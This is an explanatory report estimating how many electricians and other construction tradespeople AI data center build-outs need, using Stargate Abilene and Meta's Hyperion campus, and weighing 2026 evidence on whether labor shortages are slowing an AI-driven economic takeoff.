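# Skilled Construction Labor as a Limit on the Speed of AI Takeoff

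## What is an AI takeoff, and where does construction work enter it?

An AI takeoff is a rapid acceleration in the capability of artificial intelligence, or in economic growth because of AI, driven by feedback in which AI improves or expands AI and the better or larger AI then does the same. The most dramatic economic version is explosive growth, meaning growth of roughly 30% a year or more, about ten times the recent world rate. An economy growing 30% a year doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

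One argument that this could happen compares two growth rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. Once AI systems do about as much cognitive work as people, the combined total has to grow much faster than it does today, and the paper concludes that a century's worth of technological progress could arrive in under ten years. Part of the AI growth comes from better algorithms, which each year cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third of what it was. Another part comes from more computation, which developers have increased by about 4.5 times a year in their leading training runs. Better algorithms come from research, but more computation requires chips, and people have to install those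 chips in buildings with cooling and electricity.

The same paper notes that when some activities speed up, everything that doesn't speed up in effect slows down. Its main examples are human decisions and institutions with fixed calendars. Construction may be another example. A crew that needs nine months to fit out a building will still need nine months if the time to design the chips inside falls from ten years to ten weeks.

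### Three feedback loops

The feedback can run through software, through hardware or through industry at large, and the routes differ in how much anyone has to build.

In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms for AI. The improved systems run on existing chips, so the loop needs no construction as long as those chips suffice for the research. The loop is also fast, because a developer can run millions of copies of a powerful system in parallel as soon as it is trained, whereas even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group Forethought labels a rough note, makes this comparison.

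In the hardware loop, AI leads to more and better chips, data centers and power plants, which in turn run more AI. Chip design is mostly thinking, so AI could speed it up a great deal. Manufacturing chips requires factories that cost around $20 billion each, according to Institute for Progress' *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024). Better chips are also hard to install in old buildings, because racks of AI hardware draw far more power than most existing data centers can deliver and give off more heat than air can readily carry away. Data centers still need electricians after they are built. In *A 21st Century Goldrush*, an article by the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, a union official in Atlanta describes members fitting out a campus's fourth building while others strip obsolete servers and chillers from the first.

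The industrial loop is the widest. Machines build more machines and factories, which in turn build more, and Forethought calls the runaway form of this an industrial explosion. Forethought expects it to start later than the software loop because physical tasks are more varied, provide less data to learn from and involve real-world frictions that virtual tasks avoid. It also expects each cycle to take longer. It estimates that algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less and robot technology perhaps every one to four years, and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. In the first stage Forethought describes, there are hardly any robots. AI plans the work and instructs a large number of people doing physical labor, including some who used to work at desks. Robots take over later. The new industry would then provide AI with more energy and computing power.

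A takeoff confined to software could therefore happen from start to finish without any new buildings, but the other two loops begin with human crews on construction sites.

### From bare land to working chips

Stargate Abilene, a data center campus in west Texas, illustrates the order of the work. Crusoe developed the campus, Oracle owns its chips and OpenAI uses them. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a running record that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements, dates the start of land clearing to the end of May 2024 and estimates that the last two of the eight buildings began operating around the start of November 2026. Each building delivers 103 megawatts (MW) to its computers, for a total of 824 MW. The campus cost about $31.2 billion, including chips.

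Work on the Abilene site's power supply began before work on the buildings. The contractor Mortenson has worked on the site's transmission and substations since 2022, according to its *Abilene Data Center Development*. A substation takes power from a high-voltage transmission line and lowers the voltage to a level the campus can use. Lineworkers build the lines, and electricians do much of the work inside the substation. Abilene's first substation could supply 200 MW, enough for two buildings. A second, of 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW), was still incomplete in September 2025 and did not look finished until July 2026.

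Heavy-equipment operators come first, grading the ground and digging trenches for power feeds, fiber-optic cable and cooling water. Crews then pour foundations that must stay level under very heavy machinery. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this work and that of the other main trades. Construction laborers move materials and finish concrete throughout. Structural steel workers and welders put up the frame once the foundations can carry it, and the roof has to wait for the frame. At Abilene, the first shell was complete by December 2024, according to the project tracker Cleanview, but the building did not run at full capacity until late September 2025. The shell took about six months, and turning it into a working data center took about nine more.

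Electricians and pipefitters do most of the work of those later months. Power enters the building through transformers and switchgear, the cabinets of switches and breakers that route current and cut off a faulty circuit. Electricians then carry it to every rack. The tasks IBEW lists are the same as on any commercial job, including pulling wire, bending conduit (the pipe that protects the wire) and building panels, but the quantities are unusually large. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives over 100 kilowatts for a single modern AI rack, compared with about 10 in a data center for other uses. A contractor and a developer whom IBEW interviewed estimated that 45% to 70% of construction costs go to the electrical subcontractor, which presumably covers materials as well as wages.

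Nearly all of that power ends up as heat. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a water circuit. The water carries it outdoors to chillers, which work like large refrigerators. Pipefitters cut, weld and join the pipework, and heating and cooling technicians handle the refrigerant and connect the machines. Crane operators lift the heaviest equipment into place, including transformers that can weigh hundreds of tons. A list of occupations by the labor-market firm Chmura also includes smaller trades: sheet metal workers, telecommunications installers and millwrights, who install and align heavy machinery.

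Abilene also has its own 350 MW gas plant. In McKinsey's *The AI infrastructure of the future*, the developer, Crusoe, explains that it built the plant because wind and solar power are intermittent. According to Cleanview, Crusoe ordered the first ten turbines in December 2024, applied for an air permit the next month and finished the plant in January 2026. Other developers have also turned to on-site gas to avoid the long queues for a grid connection. At least three of the seven sites in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) use it. Building these plants adds to the construction work, since they need foundations, gas piping, wiring and specialists to install the turbines.

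Builders overlap whatever stages they can. *What hyperscale data centers teach the construction industry*, a builder's account of its own job at Abilene published in Building Design+Construction, reports that work started ten weeks after the first design meeting and that steel arrived in about six weeks because the team had detailed and ordered it early. A factory made more than 600 wall panels in two months, and crews then hung them in as little as seven days instead of the usual eight weeks. Pumps and electrical gear came on skids, ready to set in place. Prefabrication moves labor hours off the site, but factory workers still have to work them.

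Even so, Building 1 took about 16 months from land clearing to operation, within the 12 to 18 months that Virginia General Assembly's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) gives as usual for a single building. The gain at Abilene came from the size of the buildings and from constructing eight of them on staggered, overlapping schedules. Crowding limits how much work can overlap. According to the builder, it was a bigger difficulty than headcount because several trades needed the same rooms at the same time, and adding electricians would not have helped in a room already full of pipefitters.

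Commissioning, the testing of all systems before use, is the step that most has to wait for the others. ASHRAE's *Commissioning and Performance Validation*, guidance from the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, divides it into five levels. Engineers first test components at the factory, then check that they have arrived and that crews have installed them properly. At the third level, they confirm that each piece is ready to run. Mission Critical's *Commissioning at the Hyperscale Level* places the equipment's first receipt of power at this level. At the fourth, engineers test each system on its own under varying conditions. At the fifth, they run everything together and simulate failures to check, for example, whether backup power takes over when the main supply drops out.

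A specialist commissioning team leads the tests, and tradespeople work alongside it. A photograph in IBEW's *The DATA CENTER Surge* shows a journeyman, an electrician who has completed an apprenticeship, checking a large transformer for hot spots as it comes into service. These tests come at the end of the schedule, so any earlier delay leaves less time for them. Servers also have to wait until crews have cleaned and flushed the cooling loops, because dirt in the coolant can foul the plates on the chips, which ASHRAE warns can set a project back badly.

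A data center building can look finished from the outside long before it operates. When estimating timelines, Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and longer if cooling or power is missing. The third and fourth buildings at Abilene looked complete in satellite images from March 2026, but in late April Oracle still reported only 200 MW in operation, which is the capacity of the first two. Epoch AI dates the start of operation for the third and fourth to late May.

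### What it means for a constraint to bind

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage currently sets the pace, so adding more of any other input would not help. At Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, the binding constraint is power, so more roofers would not make it open sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, three of its buildings were complete in September 2026, with their cooling nearly in place, and several more were well advanced. Epoch AI projects that the campus will not operate until the end of 2028, by which time the local utility expects to have two gas-fired plants running beside it.

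The reason is that buildings and power are complements: each is worth more when there is more of the other, and in the extreme case one is useless alone. Chips, shells, cooling and power come close to the extreme. Measure each by the megawatts of computing it can support, and the capacity that works is roughly the smallest of the four:

working capacity = min(chips, shells, cooling, power)

A data center owner with chips for 1,000 MW, shells and cooling for 600 MW, and power for 300 MW can run only 300 MW. Doubling the chips adds nothing, while doubling the power raises the total to 600 MW, at which point shells and cooling become the limit. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, by Ambition Capital, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, describing the problem as having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". A warm shell is a building with power and cooling ready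 for computers. A shortage matters less when one input can substitute for another, as a megawatt from an on-site turbine can for a megawatt from the grid. Many real pairs of inputs fall between these two cases, and economists model them with a formula for weak links.

Skilled labor can delay a data center even though, as CSIS notes, it is a small part of the cost next to hardware and energy. CSIS also notes that the cost of delay is enormous. One Abilene building cost about $3.9 billion with its chips. If the owner means to recover that over five years, each month the finished equipment stands idle costs about $65 million. Suppose the building is waiting for 200 electricians at $120,000 a year, the top of the range CSIS gives for those with data center experience. Tripling their pay for a whole year would add $48 million to the original $24 million, and that increase is less than the cost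 of a single month of delay.

An owner in that position will pay almost anything, and high pay often keeps a labor shortage from delaying a single project for long, because it draws workers from elsewhere. It can't do this for all projects at once unless it also brings in new workers, and these trades take years to learn. "Money is moving that same group of people around the country," an IBEW representative said of electricians. The union has an interest in saying so, but the logic holds for any input whose total is fixed in the short run.

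CSIS uses the term binding constraint loosely when it applies it to chips, capital, power and skilled labor all at once. Strictly, several inputs are binding together only if they run out together, and on a given site one usually runs out first. At Hyperion it is apparently generating capacity. The limiting input can also change. In 2024 the Institute for Progress judged that power was fast becoming the limit, and quoted a consultant who put the build time of a data center at one to two years and the wait for energy at "three years to none". Relieving that shortage means building power plants and lines, which requires many of the same trades.

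Cheap AI would greatly increase some of these inputs and leave others unchanged. Design, scheduling, procurement and research could all become fast and nearly free, and chips could improve. Equipment operators, welders, pipefitters, electricians and lineworkers would still have to prepare the ground, join the pipe, pull the cable and test the result. Evidence can show whether a shortage of these workers is already delaying projects in 2026, but a boom several times larger could turn out differently. The question is whether the supply of these workers would set the speed of a takeoff that needs more than the existing chips.

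## How many skilled workers does a gigawatt of computing take?

A gigawatt of data center with its own new power supply takes about 11,000 person-years of site work, based on CSIS's assumptions about labor intensity (person-years per megawatt). CSIS assumes 5 person-years per megawatt of data center, 6 per megawatt of new generating capacity and 0.05 per megawatt of transmission. A person-year is one full-time worker for one year, or about 2,000 hours.

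The rates cover nearly everyone on site, including project managers, engineers and office staff as well as the trades. Electricians account for about 1,800 hours per data center megawatt, or 0.9 of the 5 person-years (18%). CSIS gives 200 to 400 hours per megawatt for a traditional office building.

### From rates to national demand

To get a national total, CSIS also has to estimate how much will be built. It bases this on capital spending, using three scenarios modeled on past booms that it first used in *The AI Power Surge*. In the low case, AI follows the dot-com boom: investment peaks in 2025 and then slows, and the country needs about 63,000 skilled workers beyond the growth already expected. In the middle case, AI follows the personal computer in the 1980s, investment surges until 2028, and the country needs more than 100,000. In the high case, AI becomes as basic to the economy as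 electricity did, investment continues through 2030, and the country needs more than 140,000. CSIS describes the scenarios as sensitivity tests, not predictions.

At the CSIS rates, 140,000 people could build about 12.7 GW of data centers a year, along with matching power plants and lines. The high case adds 50 GW of capacity by 2030, which would take them about four years to build. The headline figure of 140,000 therefore seems to be the number of workers needed in a busy year.

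One step in the model probably makes the CSIS estimate of workers needed too low. CSIS first projected 80 GW by 2030, then cut this to 50 GW because operators keep their chips only about 60% busy. Idle chips raise the cost of computing, it reasons, so a given budget pays for less of it. That would justify some reduction, but 60% of 80 is 48, so CSIS cut the projection almost as much as if idle capacity needed no construction. Electricians have to wire a whole megawatt even if the chips use 0.6 of it on average. The model may also count some workers twice, which would make the estimate too high, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics cites data centers as one reason it expects more electrician jobs, and the baseline may already include some of the workers that CSIS adds.

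### Hours and headcounts at real sites

Abilene allows a direct test of the figure of 5 person-years per megawatt. In June, Souders (2026), an Oracle executive, reported nearly 20 million worker hours and up to 9,000 workers on site in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*. Those hours equal about 10,000 person-years, or 12.1 for each of the 824 MW that the eight buildings deliver to their computers. But the "data center capacity" that CSIS counts could mean all the power a campus can draw, including for cooling. Data Center Dynamics puts that at 1.2 GW for Abilene, which lowers the rate to 8.3.

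The hours leave out work done after June 2026, when crews still had two buildings to finish, so the final rate will be higher. But they may include the campus's 350 MW gas plant. At the CSIS rate for generation, the plant would account for 2,100 person-years, and subtracting them leaves 9.6 person-years per megawatt of computing, or 6.6 per megawatt of total power. Some hours may also belong to the neighboring 672 MW expansion, which Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) shows under construction in July 2026, although Souders mentions only Oracle's data center. The rate would fall to about 5 only if all these deductions applied.

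Other counts from the site fit the 20 million hours. The developer reported more than 5,600 workers a day at one point (Crusoe) and more than 7,000 in December 2025 (Crusoe, 2025). Over the two years from June 2024, 20 million hours equals an average of 5,000 full-time workers, which is plausible for a site that grew to 9,000. *Safety is not a metric. It's a culture* (Stiles, September 2026) gives a total of nearly 23 million hours for all of Crusoe's Texas campuses.

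A second estimate comes from Chmura's *The Real Bottleneck for Data Centers Isn't Power, It's People* (YazdanPanah, 2026), which assumes 1.1 million hours of work over 20 months for a single 64 MW building, based on published industry benchmarks. That is 8.6 person-years per megawatt.

Meta's Hyperion campus is harder to use because Meta publishes headcounts but not hours. *One Year In* (Meta, 2025) reports 3,700 construction workers to date and predicts a peak of 5,000 by June 2026. *Meta Expands Louisiana Data Center Campus To 5GW* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the plan at the time was for 2 GW in nine buildings, with the last due in 2030. Estimating total labor from a peak also requires knowing how long the job lasts and how the crew size changes. In the Chmura example, the average crew is 317 and the peak about 750. If Hyperion had the same ratio and took six years, it would need about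 12,700 person-years, or 6.3 per megawatt. If it stayed at its peak for all six years, it would need 15 per megawatt.

In July 2026 Meta raised the plan to 5 GW, and ConstructConnect (2026) reports that Meta now expects more than 7,500 jobs at the peak. This is 1.5 peak workers per megawatt, compared with 2.5 in the old plan and about 11 per megawatt of computing at Abilene. The number is probably low because the schedule is longer, and spreading the same work over more years takes fewer people at a time. The peak headcounts per megawatt that developers often give local officials are therefore a poor guide to how much labor a fast build-out needs.

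The size of the peak crew affects where the workers come from. YazdanPanah tested whether a typical Midwestern labor market could staff the 64 MW building. With an average crew of about 300, only structural ironworkers and mechanical insulation workers were scarce. With the peak crew, electricians, pipefitters, sheet metal workers and millwrights were scarce too. Contractors deal with these shortages by bringing in workers from elsewhere. *Crusoe Energy's West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration* (Bernstein 2026) reports that Rosendin, the electrical contractor at Abilene, had workers from 37 states on its West Texas jobs.

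### How many of them are electricians?

CSIS says it took its mix of data center occupations from federal statistics on nonresidential building construction (NAICS 2362). That industry is an odd source for the share of electricians, because its firms are mostly general contractors, who hire electrical contractors to do the wiring. About two-thirds of all electricians work for electrical contractors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics table for May 2023 shows 858,220 employees in nonresidential building construction, of whom 13,140, or 1.5%, were electricians. The industry had nine times as many carpenters and six times as many construction managers as electricians.

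If electricians did only 1.5% of the 5 person-years, each megawatt would take about 150 hours of their time. CSIS estimates 1,800 hours, 12 times as many, so it must have used some other method. It attributes the figure to dense server racks and backup circuits but does not show the calculation. The undercount therefore does not affect the estimate for electricians. CSIS may still have undercounted pipefitters, plumbers, and heating and cooling mechanics, because together they make up only about 1.3% of the same table. If CSIS kept that share for them, it left out most of the people who build the cooling.

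Evidence from the sites suggests that 18% is near the low end for electricians' share of workers. Rosendin's crew at Abilene peaked at about 1,800 craft workers, a fifth of the site's peak workforce. Some of them may not have been electricians, but other electrical firms also worked there, so the true share was probably higher. A Rosendin subsidiary also built 60% of the electrical infrastructure in a factory, which took many hours of work off the site. At Hyperion, the IBEW, whose local there had 500 members, expected the project to need 1,000 or 2,000 electricians among its 5,000 jobs, or 20% to 40%.

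IBEW's figure of 45% to 70% is the electrical subcontractor's share of construction costs, not a share of labor, though Fortune (2026) restated it as the share for "electrical work". Most of what an electrical contractor receives does not go to electricians. *Economic Impact of Merit Shop Electrical Contractors* (2026), published by IEC, a trade association of mainly non-union contractors, estimates that the industry took in $287 billion in 2025 and employed about 548,000 electricians, or about $524,000 in revenue per electrician. Their median pay was $61,570, so about 12 cents of each dollar went to electricians' wages, and the rest paid for equipment, other staff, overhead and profit. At that rate, the IBEW range implies that electricians' wages are about 5% to 8% of the cost of building a data center. Even that may be high, since data centers use unusually expensive electrical equipment.

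The electrical share of costs also depends on who buys the equipment. At Abilene, Crusoe bought much of it and had it ready for Rosendin's electricians. If Rosendin had bought the transformers and switchgear itself, the electrical share of costs would have been larger for the same work, but the share of site hours would not have changed.

### Ten, a hundred and a thousand gigawatts a year

The United States had about 821,000 electrician jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That includes self-employed electricians and, by IEC's estimate, about 135,000 apprentices. The table below compares this total with the number of electricians needed to build data centers at three rates of labor per megawatt. One column uses the CSIS rate. The other two start from the 12.1 person-years per megawatt of computing at Abilene and assume that electricians did a fifth or two-fifths of the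 work. The last column uses the highest rate that the site data support, which rests partly on the union's forecast for Hyperion.

| Data centers built per year | CSIS: 0.9 electrician-years per MW | Abilene hours, one-fifth electricians: 2.4 per MW | Abilene hours, two-fifths electricians: 4.9 per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 9,000 (1% of the trade) | 24,000 (3%) | 49,000 (6%) |
| 100 GW | 90,000 (11%) | 240,000 (29%) | 490,000 (60%) |
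| 1,000 GW | 900,000 (110%) | 2.4 million (290%) | 4.9 million (600%) |
| Rate that would occupy every electrician | about 910 GW | about 340 GW | about 170 GW |

On any of these assumptions, building ten gigawatts a year would take a small share of the trade's workers, while building a thousand would be out of reach, at least with today's workforce and methods. A thousand gigawatts a year would mean adding most of the capacity of the existing US grid every year.

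The estimates differ most for 100 GW, where the rate used determines whether the work would be a strain or close to impossible. Not all electricians can move to data centers, because they are also needed to maintain factories and hospitals and wire houses. If, for illustration, a quarter of them could move, the limit would be about 230 GW a year at the CSIS rate, 85 GW at 2.4 electrician-years per megawatt and 42 GW at 4.9. Some places already exceed that share. Fortune (2026) reports that data centers take at least 40% of the hours worked by union building trades in the Columbus area and at least half of those worked by the electricians' local in Washington, D.C. Those regions can bring in workers from elsewhere, but the country as a whole can do so only through immigration.

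The table also leaves out power plants. CSIS does not publish a separate figure for the electricians who build them, but if electricians did just a tenth of the 6 person-years per megawatt, the CSIS figure would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 and the limit for the whole trade would fall from about 910 GW to about 550 GW. On the other hand, CSIS based its rate on racks drawing 40 to 50 kilowatts, and current AI racks draw more than 100. Having fewer racks per megawatt may reduce the labor needed for connections, although denser racks also need more pipework for cooling.

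### Lineworkers and turbine technicians

Lineworkers are a much smaller trade, with 120,170 workers in May 2023 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024). The CSIS rate for transmission is so low that the trade's size hardly seems to matter. Even if lineworkers did all the work, 100 GW a year would take 5,000 of them, and 1,000 GW a year would take 50,000, or 42% of the trade.

That rate seems implausibly low. For a 1.2 GW campus like Abilene, it allows 60 person-years for all the lines and substations, equivalent to 15 people working for the four years since Mortenson began work there. The labor needed for a transmission line also depends mainly on its length, which a rate per megawatt leaves out. If the true figure were ten times as high, adding 100 GW a year would take 42% of all lineworkers, and the existing grid would still need repairs. The trade already has to fill about 10,700 openings a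 year, according to AEI, largely to replace people who retire or leave.

On-site gas plants avoid some of the line work but need turbine specialists. CSIS doesn't list these specialists separately among its ten groups of workers. Federal statistics have a category for wind turbine technicians, who number on the order of ten thousand, but include those who install and service gas turbines in broader groups such as machinery mechanics. The build rate that would occupy a whole trade is its number of workers divided by the person-years each megawatt takes from that trade. A trade of 10,000 that spent 200 hours on each megawatt would be fully occupied at 100 GW a year, and at a lower rate in practice, because existing turbines need the same people for maintenance.

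OpenAI has asked the government to set the same figure, 100 GW of new energy capacity a year, as a national target. Its chief global affairs officer made the request in a letter to the White House science office and said the US added 51 GW in 2024 (Lehane, 2025).

### OpenAI's 20%

In the same letter, Lehane makes a much-repeated claim that OpenAI's own infrastructure plans will take, over five years, about 20% of the people who now work in trades "such as specialized electricians and mechanics". He credits an analysis that OpenAI commissioned, but the letter does not include the calculation. The claim has since changed. In *Seizing the AI opportunity*, OpenAI writes that the country will need 20% of its current skilled trades workforce over five years, without the word "specialized". According to Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026), the company needs 20%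 more tradespeople than exist today to reach 10 GW by 2030. Axios is paraphrasing an interview with Lehane, so the change may not be his.

As a share of all electricians, 20% is far too high. If 20% of the 821,000 electricians worked for five years, they would supply 821,000 electrician-years of labor. At the highest rate in the table, 10 GW of data centers takes 49,000 electrician-years. Spread over five years, that is 9,800 people at a time, or 1.2% of electricians. Even if OpenAI also had to build 10 GW of power plants, and every worker on them was an electrician, the share would be only 2.7%.

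The Axios version is even harder to accept. It would mean that one company's data centers would need about 164,000 additional electricians by 2030, more than twice the 75,900 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the trade to add between 2025 and 2035.

The original wording could still be right if "specialized electricians" means a small group, such as those with experience of high-voltage equipment or data centers. If 9,800 people are 20% of that group, it has 49,000 members. At the CSIS rate, OpenAI would need 1,800 electricians at a time, which implies a group of 9,000. The analysis may instead have counted everyone who would work on the projects at any point in the five years. At the highest rate, 20% of all electricians could pass through the sites if each stayed for about three and a half months on average.

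## Is a lack of skilled workers delaying the build-out in 2026?

Contractors report a national shortage of electricians in 2026. In July and August, 81% of construction firms with openings for electricians had difficulty filling them, a higher share than for any other trade, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026). The association (AGC) represents contractors and wants Congress to fund more training and admit more foreign construction workers, so it has a reason to stress the problem. A national shortage would be surprising, because building ten gigawatts of data centers a year would occupy only 1% to 6% of American electricians.

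### Telling a shortage from a complaint

Economists say there is a shortage when employers want more workers at the going wage than are willing to work for it. An employer who can't find an electrician at $25 an hour may be able to find one at $40. Rising pay should close the gap, because it attracts workers and leads some employers to hire fewer people. But the gap can last for years if newcomers need long training or employers are slow to raise their offers.

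A real shortage should therefore have effects that complaints about one would not. Pay should rise faster than in other work, vacancies should stay open even when employers offer more, projects should finish late because they lack workers, and contractors should turn down jobs they would like to take. Each of these can have another cause. Pay may rise because a job now involves months away from home, and a project may be late because a transformer arrived late. Seeing all four together would be stronger evidence of a shortage.

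### Pay and employment

Official pay data show signs of a shortage in some trades. The table gives average hourly earnings from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). The September figures are preliminary.

| Industry | October 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and communication line construction | $43.45 | $46.72 | 7.5% |
| Commercial and institutional building | $45.98 | $48.55 | 5.6% |
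| Electrical contractors | $41.30 | $43.54 | 5.4% |
| Plumbing, heating and air-conditioning contractors | $40.75 | $42.43 | 4.1% |
| All private employers | $36.85 | $37.86 | 2.7% |
| Residential building | $39.75 | $40.69 | 2.4% |
| Structural steel and precast concrete contractors | $38.99 | $39.09 | 0.3% |

Pay at electrical contractors rose twice as fast as in the private sector as a whole, and pay in line construction rose faster still. These averages cover all employees, including office staff, and the line category also includes telecommunications work. Still, the ranking is roughly what one would expect if data centers and the grid were driving demand. The exception is that pay at steel contractors hardly moved, although structural ironworkers were among the few trades that looked scarce even with an average-sized crew in Chmura's test of a Midwestern labor market.

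The signal is also new. According to *The State of U.S. Construction Wages* (2026), a digest of federal data by the staffing firm Amtec, median construction pay rose only 2.0% in the year to May 2025, with the gains concentrated in management and some non-electrical trades.

A 5.4% increase is small compared with what a data center owner could afford, since even tripling pay can cost less than a month's delay. But electrical contractors also wire shops, schools and houses, so a large raise at data centers might barely change the average pay of their workers. If one electrician in twenty moved from $30 an hour to $45, the average for the trade would rise by only 2.5%.

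Working hours suggest less strain. Contractors who can't hire usually ask their current workers to work longer. Dividing weekly pay by hourly pay gives an average week at electrical contractors of 39.6 hours in both October 2025 and September 2026. This average could also hide long shifts at a few large sites, but the industry as a whole was not working more overtime.

Employment has grown, so the supply of workers is not fixed. Electrical contractors had 1.119 million employees in December 2025, 1.4% more than a year earlier, according to YCharts' *US Construction, Electrical Contractors Employees* (2026). According to tables that AGC (2026) compiled from federal data, specialty contractors on nonresidential projects added 86,000 jobs, or 3.0%, in the year to August 2026, while those on housing lost 20,700, or 0.9%. Some of the nonresidential growth may therefore have come at the expense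 of housing.

### Electricians leaving homebuilding

In Abilene, a data center has drawn electrical workers away from local contractors. Gene Lantrip, a local homebuilder, told the Texas Tribune (2026) that houses now take two months longer to build than before the data center arrived. His electrical subcontractor had lost two lead men and several helpers to the site. Another electrical contractor, Scotty Wristen, had lost five workers, some after five or eight years with him. "They came, they got trained, and they left to go out there," he said. He pays $20 an hour, while the data center pays $35 plus overtime and a daily living allowance.

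Much of that gap comes from how low wages in Abilene were before. The national median for electricians is about $30 an hour, so Wristen's rate is a third below it and the data center's is about a sixth above it, excluding overtime and allowances. The owner could therefore move the local market without bidding far above the national median.

Skilled labor also appears to be tight around Columbus, Ohio, where data centers take a large share of union building hours. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026), a television report that shows data centers in nearby New Albany, describes higher wages in the skilled trades and higher costs for homes and businesses.

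These accounts are evidence of a shortage, but it is delaying houses rather than the build-out. Homebuilders can't match the pay, so they wait or train beginners. Wristen now hires teenagers straight from high school and expects four or five months of costly mistakes from each. Nationally, homebuilding has also been weak for other reasons. If homebuilders across the country were losing workers they badly needed, they would have had to raise pay quickly, but pay in residential building rose more slowly than in the private sector as a whole.

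### Vacancies, late projects and lost work

In AGC's 2026 survey, which drew 1,830 replies, 87% of firms had openings for hourly craft workers and a quarter had at least 11 unfilled craft positions. AGC stresses that 88% of firms with such openings found them at least as hard to fill as a year before, but this combines the 50% who found them harder to fill with the 38% who saw no change. Construction also always has many openings because so many people leave, with 83% of firms losing at least some new field workers within 90 days.

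Job postings are a poor measure of vacancies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can't be vibe-coded away*, cites the property firm JLL's comparison of nearly 600,000 skilled-trade postings in a year with about 150,000 people entering through apprenticeships. The difference of about 450,000 does not measure the shortage, because workers changing employers also fill postings and many people enter the trades without an apprenticeship.

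In the AGC survey, 42% of firms said that a lack of their own or their subcontractors' workers had delayed projects, down from 45% in 2025. This was the most common cause of delay, ahead of electrical equipment (29%), owners ordering a halt or redesign (28%), and slow government approvals (26%). The 42% figure doesn't reflect how long the delays lasted. Only 28% of respondents had worked on a data center in the previous year, so most of these delays happened on other projects. Firms that had done such work, however, named the availability of workers or subcontractors as their most common difficulty.

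There is least evidence that firms are turning away work. The closest measure in the survey is the 13% of firms that reported an owner canceling, postponing or scaling back a project other than a data center because its completion time was long or uncertain. More firms reported this because of rising costs (34%) or financing (27%). Rising costs include higher pay for scarce workers, but also tariffs and materials.

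### Where 349,000 comes from

Accounts of the shortage most often cite the figure of 349,000 workers from *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (2026), by Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), another trade association. The figure is an estimate from ABC's own model, not a count of vacancies. The model starts from the historical relationship between inflation-adjusted construction spending and construction employment. According to Roofing Contractor (2026), each additional $1 billion of spending creates demand for about 3,450 workers, and ABC then adjusts for current job openings, unemployment and expected retirements.

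The 349,000 figure covers all US construction, including houses, roads and roofs. Most of these workers would replace people who are likely to retire, according to Metal Construction News' *Construction Industry Needs 349K Workers To Meet Demand* (2026), so hiring all of them would increase the workforce by less than half that number.

The figure also depends heavily on the spending forecast. A year earlier, ABC had expected the industry to need 499,000 workers in 2026, because it assumed that lower interest rates would revive building. When spending stayed weak, it cut the estimate by 30%. The new estimate is the lowest since 2021, but ABC's chief economist, Anirban Basu, told CCE Online News that this reflects less construction, not an easier labor market. The estimates for 2023 and 2024 were each above half a million, according to Construction Dive's *Construction's new worker demand drops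 to 350,000 in 2026*. ABC expects the need to rise to 456,000 in 2027.

Days after ABC published its estimate, five technology companies announced spending plans for 2026 that totaled about $700 billion, up from $400 billion the year before, according to Fortune (2026). Much of that money buys chips, so applying ABC's ratio of 3,450 workers per $1 billion to the extra $300 billion, which gives more than a million workers, overstates the labor needed. The ratio is better applied to spending on data center construction, which was running at $50.7 billion a year in April, according to Census Bureau data cited by YazdanPanah. That gives about 175,000 workers, or 2% of the 8.3 million people who work in construction, and even this may be too high if data centers spend more of each dollar on equipment than other buildings do. ABC's estimate for the whole industry therefore mostly reflects other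 kinds of building, and by itself shows little about whether AI data centers lack electricians.

### A local shortage in a soft market

Construction outside the data center boom was slow in 2026. Obando (2026), in *Construction's latest economic reports reveal less confidence despite more work*, attributes contractors' pessimism to high costs and weak demand outside data centers. In AGC's survey, 37% of firms had cut their workforce by at least 5% over the year, and 34% had expanded by as much. Many small firms shrank, but 79% of firms with over $500 million in revenue, the kind that can take on a gigawatt campus, had expanded.

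Only half of US metropolitan areas gained construction jobs in the year covered by AGC's *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026), and Atlanta lost more than any other. Yet by the end of June, Georgia had become the busiest state for data center construction, ahead of Northern Virginia, according to data from the real estate firm CBRE reported in Hansen's *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (2026). These two facts are hard to reconcile with a general labor shortage. Losses on that scale should free up workers, although house framers, for example, aren't trained to terminate high-voltage cable.

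Large sites are also bad places for beginners to start. Boyd Worsham, who heads the training organization that ran the survey with AGC, told Hansen that data center jobs overwhelm him even after 45 years in the industry. The spare workers may therefore be in the same city as the unfilled jobs but not be suited to them.

In June, 4.7% of construction workers were unemployed, up from 3.4% a year earlier, an increase of 137,000 people, according to AGC (2026). By September the rate had fallen to 3.5%, and AGC's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026) describes a sharp fall in the number of experienced jobseekers. In October the rate was 3.6%, compared with 4.1% for all industries, according to Contractor Magazine's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026). Construction usually has higher unemployment than other industries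 because its jobs are temporary, so a below-average rate suggests the labor market was tight by autumn.

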